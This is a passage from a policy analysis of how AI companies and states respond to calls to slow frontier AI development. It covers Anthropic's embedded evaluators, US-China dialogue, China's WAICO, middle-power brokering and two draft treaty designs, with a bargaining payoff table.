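Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies. It gave up some secrecy and staff time but could keep training models. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, but still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

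Other American companies soon agreed to a weaker version of the first step. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's preferred name for AI), which contains voluntary commitments by companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

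Amodei considers these steps similar to his own, but an auditor usually sees less than an evaluator who works alongside the staff every day. Industrial states fought hard over the same difference in access when they negotiated nuclear safeguards.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed. The heads of OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress in the same few days as Amodei, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace. Several companies had just experienced alarming incidents of their own. They might have agreed to outside audits that autumn even if Anthropic had done nothing.

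Nobody has matched the more demanding part of the plan, slowing down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) points out that companies would first have to agree on a proper pace. They could measure it by what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between selling current models and building new ones. Leicht adds that if even one major developer refused, the danger would be almost as great as before.

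### Would states respond as companies did?

Amodei thinks companies copy practices that help their rivals recruit. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice once a few people have done so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He believes the leading company has the most influence of this kind, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep up with the others. The forfeiture claim is much the same argument applied to states.

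Governments face little of this pressure. Some researchers might move to a country because they admire its safety laws, but China is unlikely to lose many engineers that way. The six companies are also all American, so one government could invite them to the White House and set a deadline, while no authority can do this to the United States and China. In the laboratory experiments, leaders had more influence when players could punish and reward each other, and companies are much closer to that situation than states are.

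Within days of Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call to slow down as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to China's fierce opposition to anything that looks like an American attempt to contain its economy. He thinks the position may well change when Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Anthropic's first step is therefore fairly weak evidence for the authority claim. The company took a measure that required little sacrifice and was easy to reverse, and a few weeks later its own government was promoting something similar. Other states might also copy a state that admitted outside evaluators to its laboratories, especially allies that already test models. But it would be a mistake to expect the same response to a halt, which would require far more sacrifice to copy and would give those who ignored it a chance to get ahead.

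### What Trump and Xi agreed

Beijing cooperated on incidents despite its contempt for the slowdown. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Chinese and US officials had also discussed AI in trade consultations a few days earlier (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

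At the end of their summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Their separate statements used almost the same wording, but the Americans called the subject of the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the presidents met.

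The channel is a modest achievement. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it quoted welcomed the prospect of regular contact between officials. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

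The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

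On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026)). His government evidently prefers to deal only with the state whose AI capabilities are closest to its own. The United States' absence from a UN vote is therefore a poor measure of its influence, since it helps write whatever the two powers agree on.

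The bilateral talks give the forfeiture claim some support. Both participants take part because they build frontier models, and no state gained a place by restraining itself. But the talks have covered incidents, testing and human control of weapons. If the United States had a compulsory testing law, it would have just as much to contribute on these subjects, and perhaps more, because its officials would know more about American laboratories. Neither government had restricted its developers much before the talks, so they cannot show whether either would have lost its place by halting development.

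### The proposed ban as a test case

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further than any proposal under discussion in Shenzhen. It would halt advanced AI development in the United States, while Chinese laboratories could continue theirs.

After a halt, the United States would still have much to bargain with. It would keep its existing models, its data centres, its customers and, at first, its engineers. It could go on restricting chips with Dutch and Japanese help, and it would not have to close the incident channel. But its lead in models would last only about eight months if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace.

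Diplomacy has moved more slowly than that. In July 2026 the two governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump, and four months later they had a channel with no publicly named staff. The ozone treaty took more than five years of formal talks. A treaty that limited training would also need inspections, which the original ozone treaty hardly had. Unless the halt slowed China down too, the United States would probably be behind by the time negotiators reached the difficult clauses.

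The bill's pause on advanced development and its ban on superintelligence would affect the talks differently. The pause would end once an American agency finished its rules, whatever China had done by then. Development could then resume, but China could not extend the pause by accepting limits of its own. The ban has no such end point. Congress would be in a better position if both restrictions lapsed unless China accepted limits that outsiders could verify. The European Union's similar offer on emissions was too small to interest anyone, but an American halt would be worth far more to China.

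A halt could also answer China's complaint that American calls for restraint are meant to hold it back, since the law would stop only American laboratories. Some Chinese specialists are willing to listen, since two who advise on Beijing's AI diplomacy appeared by video at a discussion Sanders hosted in April (mentioned in Wong and Fedasiuk, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, 2026). But Beijing would probably remain suspicious if Washington kept its chip controls, which would be Washington's best remaining leverage. The bill would make an American offer more believable but steadily reduce what the United States could demand in return, so its sponsors would need to have talks ready to begin the day it passed.

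### China's bid for authority

China claims authority over AI rules but has not restrained its frontier laboratories. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the members, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The member countries have about 3.3 billion people, 1.4 billion of them in China.

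A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The organisation's three priorities are to help poorer countries acquire AI skills and technology, to match suppliers with users, and to support the UN's work on AI. Limiting frontier development is not among them. China has also offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

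China regulates AI at home, and its rules can delay a product, but they do not limit how powerful a model a company may train. Wong and Fedasiuk describe binding rules on the data developers may use for training, the content models may produce, and the registration and review a company must complete before offering a service to the public. These rules mostly protect the government from political criticism. For example, a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry tests how models handle territorial claims and "sensitive politics".

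The new members are joining an organisation that offers training, technology and cheap models. If China's domestic regulation had attracted them, one would expect them to be copying it, or at least to be joining an organisation that promoted it. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, in remarks that TNW repeats, that China presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race". China would have less to offer those countries if it had stopped building AI.

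American absence explains a little more. When the United States voted against the UN panel, China could side with almost every other country without giving anything up. But America's allies also voted for the panel, and hardly any of them have joined the Chinese organisation. Washington's absence made it easy for China to contrast itself with the United States, but it did not lead Europe or Japan to align with China. Many of the states that did join already had close ties to Beijing, and SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment in roads, ports and other infrastructure abroad.

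China's gains are also smaller than the number of members suggests. The founding text reflects its preferences for national sovereignty and development, but most of the other members have little AI industry, and the United States, which builds the best models, is not a member. The nuclear ban treaty had the same weakness. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may be more symbolic than substantive, but they argue that it could still spread Chinese technical standards, because countries that run Chinese models will find it convenient to adopt the rules written for those models. They therefore want the United States to take part in global forums. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will give its members a real say or lead them to accept Chinese standards.

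China has gained a platform by supplying things that other countries want. It has not given up any frontier development, so its case does little to support either the claim that restraint helps or the claim that it hurts.

### Influence from behind the frontier

Britain has tried to make itself useful to everyone who needs to know what a new model can do. Its AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models from several American companies before release. It also provides the staff for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on the first edition. When the institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed a Chinese model in 2026, British officials helped decide what counted as a dangerous capability.

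Britain has no binding law on frontier models and no company near the frontier, so this influence does not depend on British restraint. It depends on access, which the companies grant voluntarily and could withdraw. Britain also has no seat at the most important talks, where Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to compare methods of testing models. Testing models is what the British institute does best, and its methods may still reach those talks through American colleagues who use them.

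South Korea, Singapore and India have tried to act as go-betweens. *Brokerage in the Black Box*, a January 2026 study, compares case studies of the three. It starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain how advanced models reach their answers, so governments have to rely on certificates, audits and disclosure. Countries that design these well can become useful to both powers. The study identifies three strategies: delaying a commitment while keeping options open, siding with different powers on different questions, and finding language that rival camps can both accept.

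Recent diplomacy offers some examples:

- South Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025 and got all 21 members, including the United States and China, to adopt a common plan on AI.
- Singapore brought American, Chinese and other researchers together in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. It had earlier worked with American officials to show how its own testing framework corresponds to theirs, so that companies need not do the same work twice.
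- India persuaded both powers to sign the New Delhi declaration, a year after the United States had refused to sign the one from Paris.

France also brought India and South Korea into the G7's AI discussions in the summer of 2026, along with Kenya, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. None of the three go-betweens appears on SESEC's list of the Chinese organisation's members, which is consistent with a wish to stay acceptable to both sides.

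Case studies can show what these governments did, but not whether the texts would have been different without them. Choosing three active and fairly successful countries may also make the strategy look more reliable than it is. And the documents that both powers accepted were all voluntary and required little of them. A go-between can find wording that suits everyone when the stakes are low, but this would be much harder if one power wanted a limit on training and the other did not.

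South Korea is the only one of the three with a binding law on powerful models, and there is no sign that the law helped or hurt its diplomacy. For middle powers, restricting AI at home seems to matter much less than being present and having something useful to offer.

### What two treaty designs would mean for a state that has stopped

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Members would track advanced chips and let inspectors check how large data centres are used. Other states could join, but the United States and China would hold the governing seats.

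This design would be fairly favorable to an American government that had already halted. The text names the United States as a governing member, so the country would not have to keep competing to earn its seat. The limit is also the same for everyone, so a state that had acted early would not have to make a further sacrifice, as it would under cuts like the Montreal Protocol's.

The early halt could also hurt the United States because an agreement that stopped all large training runs would leave each side with the models it already had. If the United States had halted for two years while China continued, the agreement would preserve a Chinese lead. China might also ask for concessions in return for closing a working industry, even though the United States had closed its own without receiving any.

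Under the draft treaty, a middle power that had stopped developing frontier AI would get no governing seat, however good an example it had set, and could only choose whether to join. The draft's backers can argue that a treaty needs the two countries that build most frontier models far more than it needs anyone else, and that a larger council would take longer to agree. But the history of nuclear safeguards suggests that industrial states with little say in a treaty may delay joining until they get better terms.

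The second design relies on pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not sign an agreement to pace AI if it would remain in second place permanently. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to do this is to limit trade in chips and other technology that China cannot easily replace.

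Amodei hopes that pacing can preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep export controls in place while the United States and China negotiate. If Salib is right that China cares mainly about not being second for good, China has little reason to accept an agreement on those terms. An American halt would give China less reason to object, because it could catch up before signing.

The earlier bargaining example shows what a threat like Salib's would be worth. Suppose throttling would lower B's no-deal payoff by 15 and cost A 2 in lost sales.

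| What A does before the talks | Split without the threat (A/B) | Split with the threat (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps building | 50/50 | 56.5/43.5 |
| Halts, but can resume | 47.5/52.5 | 54/46 |
| Halts for good | 40/60 | 46.5/53.5 |

The threat adds 6.5 points in every row, because control over chips does not depend on whether A is still training models. A state that stopped training but could resume, and that could also restrict its rival's chip supply, would do better than one that kept training and made no threat.

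The effect may be smaller than this. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. Threatening to withhold those chips therefore gives Washington little leverage, though China still wants more advanced chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing power abroad. Washington has also loosened and tightened its chip rules within a year, so Beijing might expect the next threat not to last. Pressure may also convince a rival that it needs its own AI more urgently.

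Throttling would also require help from the Netherlands and Japan. Neither takes part in the talks between the United States and China or has a governing role in the draft agreement. But either could refuse to cooperate unless it had a say in the terms, and it wouldn't need a frontier laboratory to do so.
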